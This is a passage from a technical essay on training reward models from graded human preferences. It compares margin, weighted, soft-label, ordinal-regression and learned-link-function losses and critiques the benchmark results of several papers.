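*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives typical values for a four-grade scale: margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and soft labels of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65. The table below shows how hard each loss pushes the two rewards apart at the strongest grade. A negative number means the loss pulls them together.

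| Current gap Δ | Bradley-Terry | Margin, m = 3 | Scaled, w = 3 | Soft label, p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.50 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 | −0.003 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.12 | 0.02 | −0.04 |

The margin shifts the whole curve, so training still pushes the rewards apart strongly at a gap of 3. The weight triples the push at every gap, but the push fades at the same gaps as before. The soft label sets a finite target gap of log(0.95 / 0.05), or 2.94, and training pulls the rewards back together when the gap exceeds it.

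Disagreement among raters also affects the three losses differently. If 80% of raters call A much better and 20% call B much better, the best gap is 1.39 under both the Bradley-Terry and the scaled loss, 4.10 with the margin and 1.21 with soft labels. If the dissenters say B is only slightly better, the best gap under the scaled loss rises to 2.48, because each vote for A now counts three times as much as a vote for B. Weighting therefore changes the best gap unless all the labels on a pair have the same grade. NVIDIA's averaging leaves one label per pair, so the weight only makes that pair count for more relative to other pairs.

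The margin treats the rating as a difference in value, the soft label treats it as a choice frequency, and the weight treats it as a measure of how much the pair matters. Afsharrad and colleagues object that none of these losses comes from a model of how people assign ratings, and that developers have to pick the numbers by hand. This is clearly true of the margin. At a gap of zero and a margin of 3, the formula gives A and B a 5% chance each of being chosen, but the two chances should add up to 100% if the rater has to choose one. Soft labels are easier to defend, since p could be an estimate of the share of other raters who would make the same choice, which a developer could measure by collecting more labels.

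### Margins and weights in practice

*Llama 2* reports that the margin made the helpfulness model more accurate, especially on pairs with a large difference, but also pushed its rewards towards the two extremes. Meta dropped the margin a year later. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes this to "diminishing improvements after data scaling", so Meta seems to have found it unnecessary rather than harmful. Meta also filtered out pairs of similar responses, which in effect gives them zero weight.

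NVIDIA compared the losses on 6,766 training pairs with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the base model. The plain Bradley-Terry loss and the margin loss both scored 91.5% on RewardBench, and the scaled loss scored 92.7%. When training started from a reward model that NVIDIA had already trained to predict helpfulness scores, the plain loss scored 92.7%, the margin loss 93.0% and the scaled loss 93.7%. That starting model scored 93.0% before it was trained on any comparisons, so only the scaled loss improved on it.

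The advantage almost disappeared in DPO. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the plain, margin and scaled versions won 52.8%, 52.6% and 52.9% of comparisons, with sampling errors of nearly 3 points either way. Small gains in reward-model accuracy may not matter much for the policy.

NVIDIA kept the scaled loss for its next dataset, relying on the earlier experiment without testing the loss again. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used it to train reward models that reached 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, two harder tests. These scores came from different models and were about 10 points above the best earlier results. Most of the gain probably came from the data, since the same base model trained on HelpSteer2's preferences scored 77.3% and 68.6%. On the HelpSteer3 data, models that write a critique before giving a score did better still,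 but used more than 100 times as much compute per response.

### Ordinal regression

Afsharrad and colleagues start by modeling the rating itself with ordinal regression, which statisticians use for answers that have an order but no natural distances between them, such as "disagree", "neutral" and "agree". They assume that the rater perceives the difference between two responses with some noise, then gives the rating whose range contains the perceived difference. Training learns the boundaries between these ranges, called thresholds, together with the rewards.

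With three grades in each direction and positive thresholds t1 < t2 < t3, the probabilities are

P(A much better) = σ(Δ − t3)

P(A better) = σ(Δ − t2) − σ(Δ − t3)

P(A slightly better) = σ(Δ − t1) − σ(Δ − t2)

P(tie) = σ(Δ + t1) − σ(Δ − t1).

The formulas for B are the same with −Δ in place of Δ. The loss is the negative log probability of the rater's rating. With no ties and only one grade in each direction, this is the Bradley-Terry loss.

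The table shows the predictions for illustrative thresholds of 0.5, 1.5 and 3.

| Reward gap Δ | B better, any grade | Tie | A slightly better | A better | A much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 24% | 20% | 13% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 11% | 20% | 35% | 27% |
| 4 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 19% | 73% |

Every grade except "much better" has a finite target gap, halfway between its two thresholds. With these numbers, a pair that everyone calls "slightly better" settles at a gap of 1, and a pair that everyone calls "better" settles at 2.25. The corrected typo that nearly everyone notices would therefore get a small reward gap, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss would keep widening it.

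Grades can also reduce the distortion from unequal noise. In the two-prompt example, A was better by 1 on both prompts, but unequal noise led to Bradley-Terry gaps of 2 and 0.5. Suppose raters call A slightly better when they perceive a difference of up to 1, better from 1 to 2, and much better above 2, and grade B the same way. Half of the raters on each prompt will then call A better or much better, because the noise is equally likely to push the perceived difference above or below 1. If we fit the ordinal model with these thresholds, the gaps are about 1.0 and 0.85.

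The ordinal model makes this correction even though it still assumes the same noise for every pair. Binary choices show only how often the perceived difference is above zero, while grades also show roughly where its centre lies. The correction requires "better" to mean the same difference in value on both prompts.

### Why the scale needs a penalty

Learning the thresholds creates a new problem because training can keep increasing them and the rewards without limit. Suppose every training pair has a reward gap within the range for its rating. Doubling all the rewards and thresholds keeps every gap in its range but moves it further from the boundaries, so the loss falls. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that the loss then approaches zero as the scale grows, and no finite solution minimizes it.

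The theorem applies only if every training pair is in the right range. A pair in the wrong range adds a loss that grows in proportion to the scale, which eventually stops the scale from growing. Genuine disagreement among raters would therefore keep the scale finite, but NVIDIA's averaging and filtering remove much of it. When Afsharrad and colleagues trained without any penalty, the thresholds and rewards kept growing throughout the run.

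To fix this, they add λ times the sum of the squared thresholds to the loss. Because a reward gap has to stay near the thresholds for its rating, λ also partly determines the size of the rewards. A developer who changes λ may therefore have to tune the KL coefficient β again. Values of λ from 0.1 to 5 worked best. At 0.1, the thresholds sometimes jumped from one stable level to another during training, and the researchers excluded models saved during those jumps.

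A second theorem shows that if swapping the two responses always reverses the rating, the thresholds for B must mirror those for A, which leaves three thresholds to learn instead of six. Afsharrad and colleagues suggest that biases such as loss aversion might make real thresholds asymmetric. But the order of the responses is arbitrary, so calling the first one much better is the same judgment as calling the second one much worse. Asymmetric thresholds could mainly capture a preference for one position. HelpSteer2's annotators slightly favoured the second response, by 41.6% to 36.5%, though stronger models may have written more of the second responses. The symmetric version scored higher than the asymmetric one in 10 of 12 comparisons.

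### Results on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3

Afsharrad and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B on each dataset. The table compares the symmetric ordinal loss with the best of the margin, scaled and soft-label losses in each case.

| Data and base model | RewardBench, ordinal | RewardBench, best simpler loss | RM-Bench, ordinal | RM-Bench, best simpler loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
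| HelpSteer2, Llama | 84.3% | 80.2% (margin) | 65.1% | 65.7% (margin) |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 77.9% | 80.0% (scaled) | 64.7% | 63.0% (scaled) |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.8% | 80.7% (soft label) | 63.7% | 62.7% (soft label) |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 80.7% | 80.5% (soft label) | 67.6% | 67.3% (scaled) |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 74.9% | 75.6% (scaled) | 60.1% | 62.0% (margin) |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 76.4% | 73.0% (scaled) | 61.5% | 60.9% (margin) |

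The ordinal loss beat the best of the simpler losses in 7 of the 12 comparisons. This is a demanding test, because nobody knows in advance which simpler loss will do best. Averaged over all 12, the ordinal loss scored 71.1%, the scaled loss 69.4%, the margin loss 69.1% and soft labels 66.8%.

A lead of 2 points isn't much when each result comes from a single training run. In another experiment, Afsharrad and colleagues moved HelpSteer2 ratings up or down by one level at random. RewardBench scores fell from 84.3% to 80.8% when they moved three-quarters of the ratings, but rose to 84.6% when they moved all of them. More noise is unlikely to have helped, so scores probably vary by a few points from run to run.

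That experiment also casts doubt on how much the exact grades matter. Moving a rating by one level can turn a slight preference into a tie, but can't reverse it. If a reward model does equally well with every rating off by one level, its benchmark scores depend mostly on which response people preferred, and perhaps roughly on how strongly they preferred it.

The 12 comparisons don't include the plain Bradley-Terry loss, so they can't show whether using the ratings is better than ignoring them. Afsharrad and colleagues made that comparison once, with Llama and HelpSteer2. The model trained with the plain loss made 433 errors on RewardBench's 2,985 pairs, and the one trained with the ordinal loss made 282, which is a substantial improvement if other runs give similar results.

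### Predicting the grade

An ordinal model can also predict how strong a preference a rater will report. On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, it predicted the exact strength level for 29.7% and came within one level for 72.5%. The paper's headline figure of about 85% within one level comes from HelpSteer3, where about 55% of predictions were exact.

About 22% of HelpSteer2 pairs are ties and another 33% are slight preferences. If the held-out pairs are similar, always predicting a tie would be exactly right for 22% and within one level for 55%. The model clearly beats this baseline, but by less than one might assume from the 72.5% alone. In most of HelpSteer3, the most common ratings are near "better", the middle of the three grades. Predicting "better" for the preferred response is within one level of every rating in its favour, so a high score there mainly requires identifying which response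 was preferred.

Afsharrad and colleagues also fitted thresholds to reward models already trained with the simpler losses. The resulting predictions were within one level of the label for only 37% to 49% of held-out pairs, which the researchers see as evidence that the model has to learn thresholds and rewards together. But always predicting a tie would have done better, so something probably went wrong with the fitted thresholds. The researchers fitted them on the same pairs used to train the reward models, where memorised labels could have made the reward gaps larger than on new pairs. Fitting the thresholds on separate data would be a fairer test.

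### Are the mistakes really smaller?

The most striking result is that the ordinal model's mistakes were much smaller. When the plain Bradley-Terry model ranked a RewardBench pair in the wrong order, it scored the rejected response 3.827 higher than the chosen one on average. The ordinal model's average was 0.501, which is 87% lower. Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that the ordinal model makes mistakes only when its confidence is low.

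But the researchers measured errors in raw reward units and don't mention putting the two models on a common scale. The penalty on the thresholds keeps the ordinal model's rewards small, while nothing similar limits the Bradley-Terry model. The Bradley-Terry model's largest errors were about 20, compared with about 2.5 for the ordinal model. Both the average and the largest error differ by a factor of roughly 8, as they would if the Bradley-Terry model's rewards were simply 8 times as large. The researchers do describe the ordinal model's errors as more tightly concentrated, so there may also be a real difference.

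Researchers could compare the reward models by dividing each model's errors by its average reward gap on correctly ordered pairs. For reinforcement learning, they could train a policy with each reward model and choose β separately for each one, since a larger β cancels a uniform increase in the scale of the rewards.

### Do raters use the scale alike?

All of these losses assume that "much better" means about the same thing to every annotator. In HelpSteer2, agreement on the raw ratings was moderate, with a Cohen's κ of 0.489, weighted to penalise large disagreements more than small ones. It rose to 0.878 after NVIDIA kept only the three closest ratings for each pair and dropped ties and pairs with widely spread ratings. Keeping the ratings that agree naturally raises κ, so 0.878 describes the cleaned dataset and is weak evidence of how well the annotators agreed.

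Two companies managed HelpSteer3's more than 6,400 annotators, who came from 77 countries and regions. Scale AI handled the general, science and code parts, where most ratings were near "better" in one direction or the other. A company called Translated handled the multilingual part, where ratings clustered around zero. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgments, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and so the responses differed less.

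Neither explanation seems sufficient. Scale AI's annotators also rated HelpSteer2, and those ratings clustered around zero. The multilingual and code prompts both came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users shared, but the code prompts got strong ratings. The annotators, the tasks and the models that wrote the responses all differed between these datasets. NVIDIA would need both companies to rate the same pairs to separate the causes.

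If one group uses stronger words for the same difference, the simpler losses give its pairs larger margins, larger weights or higher soft labels. With Llama 2's margins, moving up one grade raises the target gap by about 1, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Ordinal regression allows a better solution, because a developer could learn separate thresholds for each group while keeping the rewards in common. Learning thresholds for each person would be harder. HelpSteer3's annotators averaged roughly 20 to 30 ratings each, which is few for estimating three thresholds.

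### Comparing one preference with another

Chittepu and colleagues avoid the rating scale by asking which of two preferences is stronger. The rater sees one pair in which A beat B and another in which C beat D, possibly for a different prompt, and says which response won by more. Two raters could give the same answer even if one calls everything "much better" and the other rarely does.

In principle, asking people how strongly they prefer one option to another reveals more about value than asking only which they prefer. If the difference in value between A and B equals the difference between B and C, the difference between A and C must be twice as large, however noisy people's choices are. The idea comes from MACBETH, a method from the 1990s that helps decision-makers build a numerical scale from judgments about differences.

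Their version of DPO uses the loss

−log σ(Δ of the stronger pair − Δ of the weaker pair).

Training treats the weaker pair's gap as a fixed margin and updates the policy only on the stronger pair, because otherwise it could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. Training was unstable at first because each gap has to exceed another gap that may also be growing. Chittepu and colleagues therefore limit the margin to between 0 and 10 and calculate it with a slowly changing copy of the policy.

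Only the stronger pair in each comparison gets an update, so how a developer matches pairs affects how often each one is updated. With random matching, a preference stronger than 90% of the others gets an update in about 90% of its comparisons, and one stronger than only 10% gets an update in about 10%. This gives strong preferences extra weight, in addition to the margin. A developer can instead match every preference with the same number of weaker ones. In the earlier results, this raised preference accuracy, but random matching gave a better policy.

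The next table gives results for Llama-3.2-3B. The labels came from scores that language models gave to responses in UltraFeedback. The win rates are against ordinary DPO, as judged by a reward model trained on UltraFeedback. The last column shows the rank correlation between learned gaps and differences in UltraFeedback scores.

| Method | Win rate against DPO | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Correlation |
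|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | – | 11.7% | 0.30 |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 54.9% | 11.7% | 0.30 |
| Margin equal to score difference | 61.3% | 12.4% | 0.35 |
| Weight equal to score difference | 53.7% | 11.0% | 0.35 |
| Compared preferences, equal treatment | 57.8% | 12.3% | 0.37 |
| Compared preferences, random matching | 62.4% | 14.2% | 0.37 |

Random matching did at least as well as using the exact score differences, even though the policy was trained only on which difference was larger. Its win rate was 1.1 points higher, which is within the uncertainty. Random matching also trained on twice as many examples, but this probably doesn't explain the result, because the best of the other methods reached 59.5% when trained for twice as long. However, every method used β = 0.1, and margins of up to 10 can move a policy much further from the reference model than the alternatives do. A comparison at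 equal KL divergence would be more informative.

Margins worked better than weights here, but NVIDIA found that weights gave higher reward-model accuracy and that there was almost no difference in DPO. Neither method seems better in general.

Chittepu and colleagues also had GPT-4.1-mini compare the strength of preferences directly, using 5,000 pairs. The win rate was 62.2%, compared with 56.9% for margins from the scores and 50.7% for weights. None of these experiments used human raters. A person would have to read up to two prompts and four responses to give one label, and nobody has shown that people make such comparisons more consistently than they use a rating scale.

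### A distribution of ratings for each response

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) moves the ratings from the rater to the reward model. Its Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model gives each response a probability for every rating from 1 to 9, using the probabilities that a language model assigns to those digits as its next token. The predicted probability that A beats B is the chance that a rating drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B:

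P(A beats B) = sum over all ratings a > b of p(a for A) × p(b for B).

For example, if A gets a 6 or an 8 with equal probability and B gets a 5 or a 7, A wins three times out of four. The loss is minus the logarithm of this probability, so ordinary binary labels are enough for training. A response's reward is its average rating, so the gap between two rewards can't exceed 8, even if raters always agree. A wide distribution can also show that people disagree about a response.

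Binary labels record only which response won, so these ratings don't automatically correspond to real quality. The researchers therefore label each response good, normal or bad, and train the model to rate good responses 7 to 9, normal ones 4 to 6 and bad ones 1 to 3. Rewarding only ratings within the right range would remove the incentive to separate the two responses further, so the loss also counts some combinations outside these ranges. The labels fix the zero point that the Bradley-Terry model leaves arbitrary, so a developer can reject a bad response without comparing it with another.

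The paper reports gains of 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models, but those models differ in size and training data. In a more controlled test with the same 32-billion-parameter model, switching to the Bradley-Terry loss lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points. Quality labels improved results on tasks with checkable answers by 1.1 to 2.1 points but lowered RewardBench scores for all four model sizes. The researchers suspect noise in the labels, which came from an AI system with simple manual corrections.

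The role-play data combined 31,000 examples that had more careful quality labels with 31,000 general preference pairs that did not. The table compares four 7-billion-parameter reward models. The last column shows how often the highest-scoring of 5 to 10 responses was not a bad one.

| Reward model | Preference accuracy | Top response not bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 73.8% | 54.3% |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin | 75.3% | 55.7% |
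| Ordinal probabilistic | 74.4% | 56.1% |
| Ordinal probabilistic with quality labels | 75.8% | 59.3% |

The simple margin was almost as accurate as the full method. The quality labels helped more with avoiding bad responses than with accuracy, and avoiding bad responses is closer to what the labels record.

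## Learning the link function instead of assuming it

Even ordinal regression, which learns its thresholds from human ratings, keeps the logistic curve. A developer could also learn the link function from people's choices. This is worthwhile only if the true curve differs noticeably from the logistic one and the rewards are used for something that depends on the size of the gaps between them.

### When the curve hardly matters

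In 1992 the statistician Hal Stern asked whether all linear paired-comparison models are empirically equivalent. These models give each item a score and turn the difference between two scores into a probability. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) describes a family of link functions that Stern proposed, based on a game in which two players score points at random moments. A player with reward r scores at a rate of exp(r), and the link function gives the probability that one player reaches k points first.

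For k = 1 this is the Bradley-Terry model. A larger k means a longer race, in which luck matters less, so the curve gets steeper, but rescaling the rewards removes most of the difference. After rescaling, a very large k gives the normal curve of the Thurstone-Mosteller model. A k close to zero (the formula also accepts fractions) gives a Laplace curve, which approaches certainty more slowly.

Suppose raters prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. The table shows how often each of five curves predicts raters will prefer A to C. The last column shows how many times larger the reward gap is at 99% agreement than at 73%.

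| Link function | Predicted rate, A over C | Gap at 99% / gap at 73% |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 89% | 3.8 |
| Logistic | 88% | 4.6 |
| Laplace | 85% | 6.3 |
| Cauchy | 84% | 36 |
| Average of two shifted logistic curves | 99.8% | 1.7 |

The first three curves belong to Stern's family and make similar predictions. Distinguishing the normal curve from the logistic one would take about 4,000 comparisons of A with C, even if we knew the other two rates exactly. Preference datasets rarely compare the same pair twice, so the difference hardly matters for predicting choices at these rates.

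The choice of link function matters more for near-certain preferences, where different functions assign quite different reward gaps to the same choice rate. A policy trained with a KL penalty depends on those gaps.

The last two curves lie outside Stern's family and behave very differently. The shifted one is the average of σ(4(Δ − 1.5)) and σ(4(Δ + 1.5)). Real raters could produce it if they strongly favoured whichever response they saw first and the order was random. If the developer recorded the order, adding a term for position bias to the Bradley-Terry model, as Frauen and colleagues do, is simpler than using a new curve.

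### When order is enough

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model doesn't need correct choice probabilities, only the right ordering of responses, which they call order consistency. Any increasing transformation of the true reward has this property.

They also prove that a model which matches nearly all of the noisy labels gets nearly all of the true order right, but this guarantee is weak in practice. For a model that matches 99% of the labels, their formula gives a lower bound of at most 60% on the share of pairs ordered correctly, and reward models trained on human choices usually match far fewer labels than that. A simpler argument is more useful, namely that if raters pick the better response more than half the time on every pair, the true order agrees with more labels than any other order.

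Their alternative to the Bradley-Terry loss is an ordinary classifier that predicts whether a response won its comparison, without using the opposing response as input. The log-odds of winning serve as the reward. This allows developers to use standard methods such as decision trees, but it changes the meaning of the gap between two responses' rewards. If A beats B 73% of the time and neither is compared with any other response, A's reward is 0.99 and B's is −0.99, so the gap is twice the Bradley-Terry gap.

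Unlike the Bradley-Terry model, the classifier also ignores the quality of the responses that each response is compared with. A good response compared mostly with other good ones wins about half the time, so the classifier could rank it below a mediocre response that wins more often because it is compared mostly with bad ones.

Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in over 12,000 runs. They used six language models, two Anthropic datasets (helpfulness and harmlessness), six levels of label noise and four dataset sizes. A published reward model served as the rater. The trained reward models then picked the best of 500 responses, and the published model scored the chosen response.

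The classifiers usually did better than the Bradley-Terry model at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, which is an unusually low error rate for human data.

However, we can learn little from these results about wrong link functions. The simulated rater chose the better response with probability σ(b × difference in reward), where b set the noise level, so the logistic curve was correct in every run. The classifiers must have done better for some other reason, perhaps because they were less affected by noisy labels.

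The reward models were also better when the simulated rater compared responses to different prompts, especially if responses to the same prompt were similar in quality. Sun and colleagues explain that rewards differ more across prompts, which makes the labels more accurate. In their example with normally distributed rewards, raters label about 67% of pairs correctly, and 78% if the rewards are spread twice as widely.

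It is unclear whether this would work with people. A reward model can score a poem and a tax answer separately and subtract one score from the other, but a person would struggle to say which is better. If the published reward model learned only from comparisons within prompts, the differences between its scores across prompts also contain an arbitrary constant.

Best-of-n sampling, which the experiments used, only requires a reward model to rank responses correctly, but training with a KL penalty also depends on the gaps between rewards. Suppose the true rewards of three responses are 2, 1 and 0, and a reward model learns their squares, 4, 1 and 0, which preserve the order. With the true rewards, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of the first response over the second by the same factor as its odds of the second over the third. With the squares, the logarithm of the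 first factor is three times that of the second, and no choice of β can correct this.

Squaring the rewards also changes how policies compare on average reward. A policy that always writes the middle response has the same average true reward as one that writes the best and the worst equally often, but the second policy's average is twice as high when the rewards are squared.

### Fitting a curve to observed choices

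Yamasaki learns the link function with isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as the reward gap rises. The method first fits rewards with the ordinary logistic curve. It then sorts the pairs by reward gap and looks at how often the higher-scored item actually won. Take five pairs:

| Reward gap | Logistic prediction | Observed rate | Fitted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
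| 0.2 | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 0.6 | 65% | 72% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 73% | 66% | 67% |
| 1.5 | 82% | 63% | 67% |
| 2.2 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The observed rate falls from 72% to 66% and then to 63%, which an increasing curve can't reproduce. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm replaces neighbouring values that are out of order with their average. Merging the first two gives 69%, which is still above 63%, so the algorithm averages all three to 67%. The sequence no longer falls, so the algorithm stops.

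Straight lines connect the points, so the prediction for a gap of 1.85 is 78.5%. For gaps above 2.2, the curve stays at 90%. The method also includes each pair in reverse (for example, a gap of −0.2 with a rate of 45%), which makes the curve symmetric. It then holds the curve fixed and adjusts the rewards to fit it. It can repeat both the curve fitting and the reward adjustment.

Flat stretches in the learned curve are a drawback for reward modelling. Gaps of 0.6 and 1.5 fall on the same flat stretch and predict the same choices, so the data can't determine which is right. A small change in the reward also leaves the loss unchanged there, so the gradient is zero and a neural network can't learn from it. Yamasaki ranks players by their average predicted win rate (Borda count) instead of their fitted scores. The curve can also reach 0% or 100%, where a single upset makes the log loss infinite,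 so Yamasaki uses squared error.

Repeating the two steps too often causes overfitting, so Yamasaki chose the number of repetitions by cross-validation. The next table shows the squared error on held-out pairs from three sports after training on 10% or 90% of the pairs.

| Data | Logistic, 10% | Isotonic, 10% | Logistic, 90% | Isotonic, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premier League football, 20 teams | 0.219 | 0.213 | 0.088 | 0.089 |
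| Major League Baseball, 30 teams | 0.141 | 0.136 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| ATP tennis, 457 players | 0.427 | 0.414 | 0.254 | 0.253 |

The learned curve helps when data are scarce, but with plentiful data it makes almost no difference in football and baseball. Yamasaki attributes the gains on scarce data to overfitting by the logistic model, which can assign extreme scores after a few matches, and suggests that a wrong link function may explain the gains in tennis. But most tennis pairs met only once, so predicting 50% for every match would give an error of at most 0.25. Both models had larger errors than that, which suggests overfitting in tennis too.

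Rankings also improved slightly, partly because the isotonic model declares more ties when it can't separate two players.

Simulations give clearer evidence. Learning the link function improved predictions even with plenty of data when the true function was Cauchy, but only with scarce data when it was logistic. Learning it can therefore correct for a badly wrong assumption, but the sports results give little sign that the logistic assumption is badly wrong.

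### Learning a policy with an unknown curve

Kallus extends the idea to language models with a method called semiparametric preference optimization. It works like DPO but leaves the link function open. The only assumptions about choices are that each response has a reward and that

P(A preferred to B) = F(r(A) − r(B)),

where F is some unknown increasing curve, the same for every pair.

The goal is the policy with the highest average reward among those within a fixed budget of average KL divergence from the reference model. Some value of β makes the KL-penalised policy use exactly this budget. As in DPO, the reward gap then equals β × h, where h is the gap in log ratios between the two responses. Substituting this gives

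P(A preferred to B) = F(β × h) = G(h).

G is also an unknown increasing curve, and it absorbs β. Statisticians call this a single-index model because the prompt and the two responses affect the choice only through the single number h.

Training can therefore determine the log ratios only up to a common factor, but the KL budget makes that factor irrelevant. After training, the developer divides the log ratios by a number, adjusting that number until the average KL divergence on a sample of prompts meets the budget. If training had produced log ratios twice as large, the developer would divide by a number twice as large and get the same policy.

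For a language model, the exact rescaled policy is hard to sample from. Kallus instead mixes the reference model's and the trained model's scores for each next token, which is a good approximation when the two models are similar.

### Why three responses are needed

Multiplying every reward gap by the same factor is harmless, but worse distortions could go undetected if the link function is unknown. Suppose each prompt had only two possible responses, and raters preferred the better one 60%, 73% and 95% of the time on three prompts. Reward gaps of 1, 2 and 3 would fit these rates under one link function, but gaps of 1, 2 and 100 would fit them just as well under another.

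A third response removes this freedom because gaps are additive. In the earlier example, raters preferred A to B and B to C 73% of the time, and A to C 95% of the time. If we call the gap at 73% one unit, A and C are two units apart, so the curve must pass through 95% at two units. The logistic curve gives 88% at two units, but a learned curve can fit all three rates exactly.

Other prompts fill in the rest of the curve. If raters prefer D to E and E to F 62% of the time, and D to F 73% of the time, then 62% corresponds to half a unit. Enough such triples determine the whole curve, up to the choice of unit. Kallus proves this using Cauchy's functional equation, which implies that an increasing transformation of the gaps that preserves all their sums can only multiply them by a constant.

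The proof doesn't require several labels for every prompt, but each of the three pairs must have some chance of appearing in the data. Most preference datasets contain one pair per prompt, so in practice the method has to combine evidence from similar prompts and rely on the network to generalise correctly between them.

### Three ways to train the policy

The profiled method alternates between fitting the best increasing curve for the current policy by isotonic regression and updating the policy with that curve held fixed. Kallus proves that, under suitable conditions, the ideal version finds the right policy with enough data, but gives no rate of convergence. The loss can change abruptly as the curve changes, which makes training difficult. For language models, Kallus smooths the curve and mixes in 5% of the logistic curve so that flat stretches still provide a gradient.

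The orthogonalized method estimates the choice rate at each value of h by averaging the labels of other pairs with similar values. Its advantage is that small errors in the estimated curve have little effect on the policy, roughly proportional to their square. But the curve can fall as well as rise as h increases, so a policy that prefers all the worse responses fits the labels equally well. After training, the developer has to check whether h is positively correlated with the labels and reverse its sign if not.

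The ranking method avoids estimating the curve. Whatever its shape, a larger h should mean a higher chance that raters pick the first response. The method therefore takes two labelled pairs at a time, lists one with its winner first and the other with its loser first, and tries to give the former the larger h. If h₁ and h₂ are the gaps between winner and loser in the two pairs, this means h₁ > −h₂. The practical version uses the loss

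−log σ(h₁ + h₂),

averaged over all combinations of pairs in a batch. No rater has to compare the two pairs. This smooth loss brings the logistic function back, however, and Kallus's guarantee covers only the ideal version, which counts correct orderings.

That guarantee is also weaker than the one for the orthogonalized method. For one fairly complex class of policies, halving the bound on the error takes about 16 times as much data with the orthogonalized method and about 4,096 times as much with the ranking method. These are worst-case bounds, so they are a poor guide to which method works better on a real dataset.

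All the guarantees assume that the network can express the best policy. If it can't, the three methods may settle on different policies.

### Tests with shifted curves

Kallus tested the methods on simulated choices among ten actions, using small neural networks. The link function was the average of two shifted logistic curves, as in the last row of the first table, with shifts from 0 (an ordinary logistic curve) to 1.5. Each policy had a KL budget of 0.2 and trained on 1,000 preference pairs. Kallus repeated the experiment 1,000 times.

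At a shift of 1.5, raters pick the better action 56% of the time when it is better by 1 and 94% of the time when it is better by 2. The log-odds are 0.24 and 2.76, so fitting DPO's logistic curve makes the second difference more than 11 times the first, when it is only twice as large.

With no shift, all four methods did well. As the shift grew, DPO's average reward fell. The ranking method's reward also fell because of its logistic loss, though somewhat less than DPO's at small shifts. The profiled method did less well overall, but its reward stayed nearly constant. The orthogonalized method did best at every shift.

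This is good evidence that the methods work when their assumptions hold. The best policy came from a network of the same design as the ones in training, and every choice followed the same curve.

The language-model test used Qwen3-0.6B and 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The model wrote two responses to each prompt, and a Skywork reward model supplied the true reward. The simulated labels again came from shifted logistic curves. DPO and the three new methods performed similarly with no shift, but DPO deteriorated with larger shifts while the new methods held up better. The ranking method was the most stable here, and the other two were noisy.

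Kallus advises reading these results qualitatively, since there were only four replications. The runs were also very short. At the default 100 steps with four pairs each, a policy trained on only about 400 of the 5,000 pairs. The evaluation used 64 prompts from the same set, and no human choices were involved. The experiment shows that the methods can run on a language model, but not that people's choices depart from the logistic curve enough for the methods to help.

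### A shared curve can't correct unequal noise

Kallus's model allows any curve but uses the same one for every prompt. In the two-prompt example, A was better by the same amount on both prompts, yet raters chose it 88% of the time on one and 62% on the other. Under any increasing curve, the prompt with the 88% rate gets the larger gap, so no learned link function can make the gaps equal. The model would also assign a larger gap to the corrected typo that nearly everyone notices than to the choice between surgery and medication.

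Learning the curve can even hide the fact that some pairs are easier to compare than others. The rates of 73%, 73% and 95% might come from a logistic curve and a pair, A and C, that raters find unusually easy to compare. The learned curve would still fit the choices perfectly, because its shape would change to account for the whole discrepancy. More triples could expose the mistake, but only if they implied different curves.

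Fitting a separate curve to each kind of prompt doesn't solve this either, because each curve would have its own arbitrary unit. If the noise in raters' judgements had the same shape for maths answers and poems, but half the scale for maths, the two fitted curves would be identical after a change of unit. The developer couldn't tell from the raters' choices how to divide the KL budget between maths and poems.

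Kallus also considers letting the curve differ for every pair, requiring only that equally good responses split the vote evenly. The choices then show which response is better but not by how much. Econometricians can still recover the relative sizes of the gaps if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, but Kallus doubts this is possible for much more complex rewards, such as a neural network's. To correct unequal noise, a developer would need something besides the choices, such as graded ratings, response times, or the kind of distance between responses that the moderate utility model uses.

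### Giving up the single score

A more radical option is to drop the reward and use a general preference model, a network that takes both responses as input and can represent circular preferences. Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which uses such a model to look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. They also argue, in a point Sun and colleagues cite, that maximising a Bradley-Terry score can be a different goal from winning comparisons.

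Suppose raters prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% of the time, and C to A 60% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. Frauen and colleagues define several ranking scores directly from choice probabilities, without a link function. One is the average win rate. Another, rank centrality, is the share of time a hypothetical rater would spend on each option if they kept switching to a different one, with better-liked alternatives more likely. The table compares these two scores with the Nash policy, ignoring any KL penalty.

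| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 65% | 35% | 50% |
| Rank centrality | 34% | 28% | 38% |
| Share of responses under the Nash policy | 17% | 17% | 67% |

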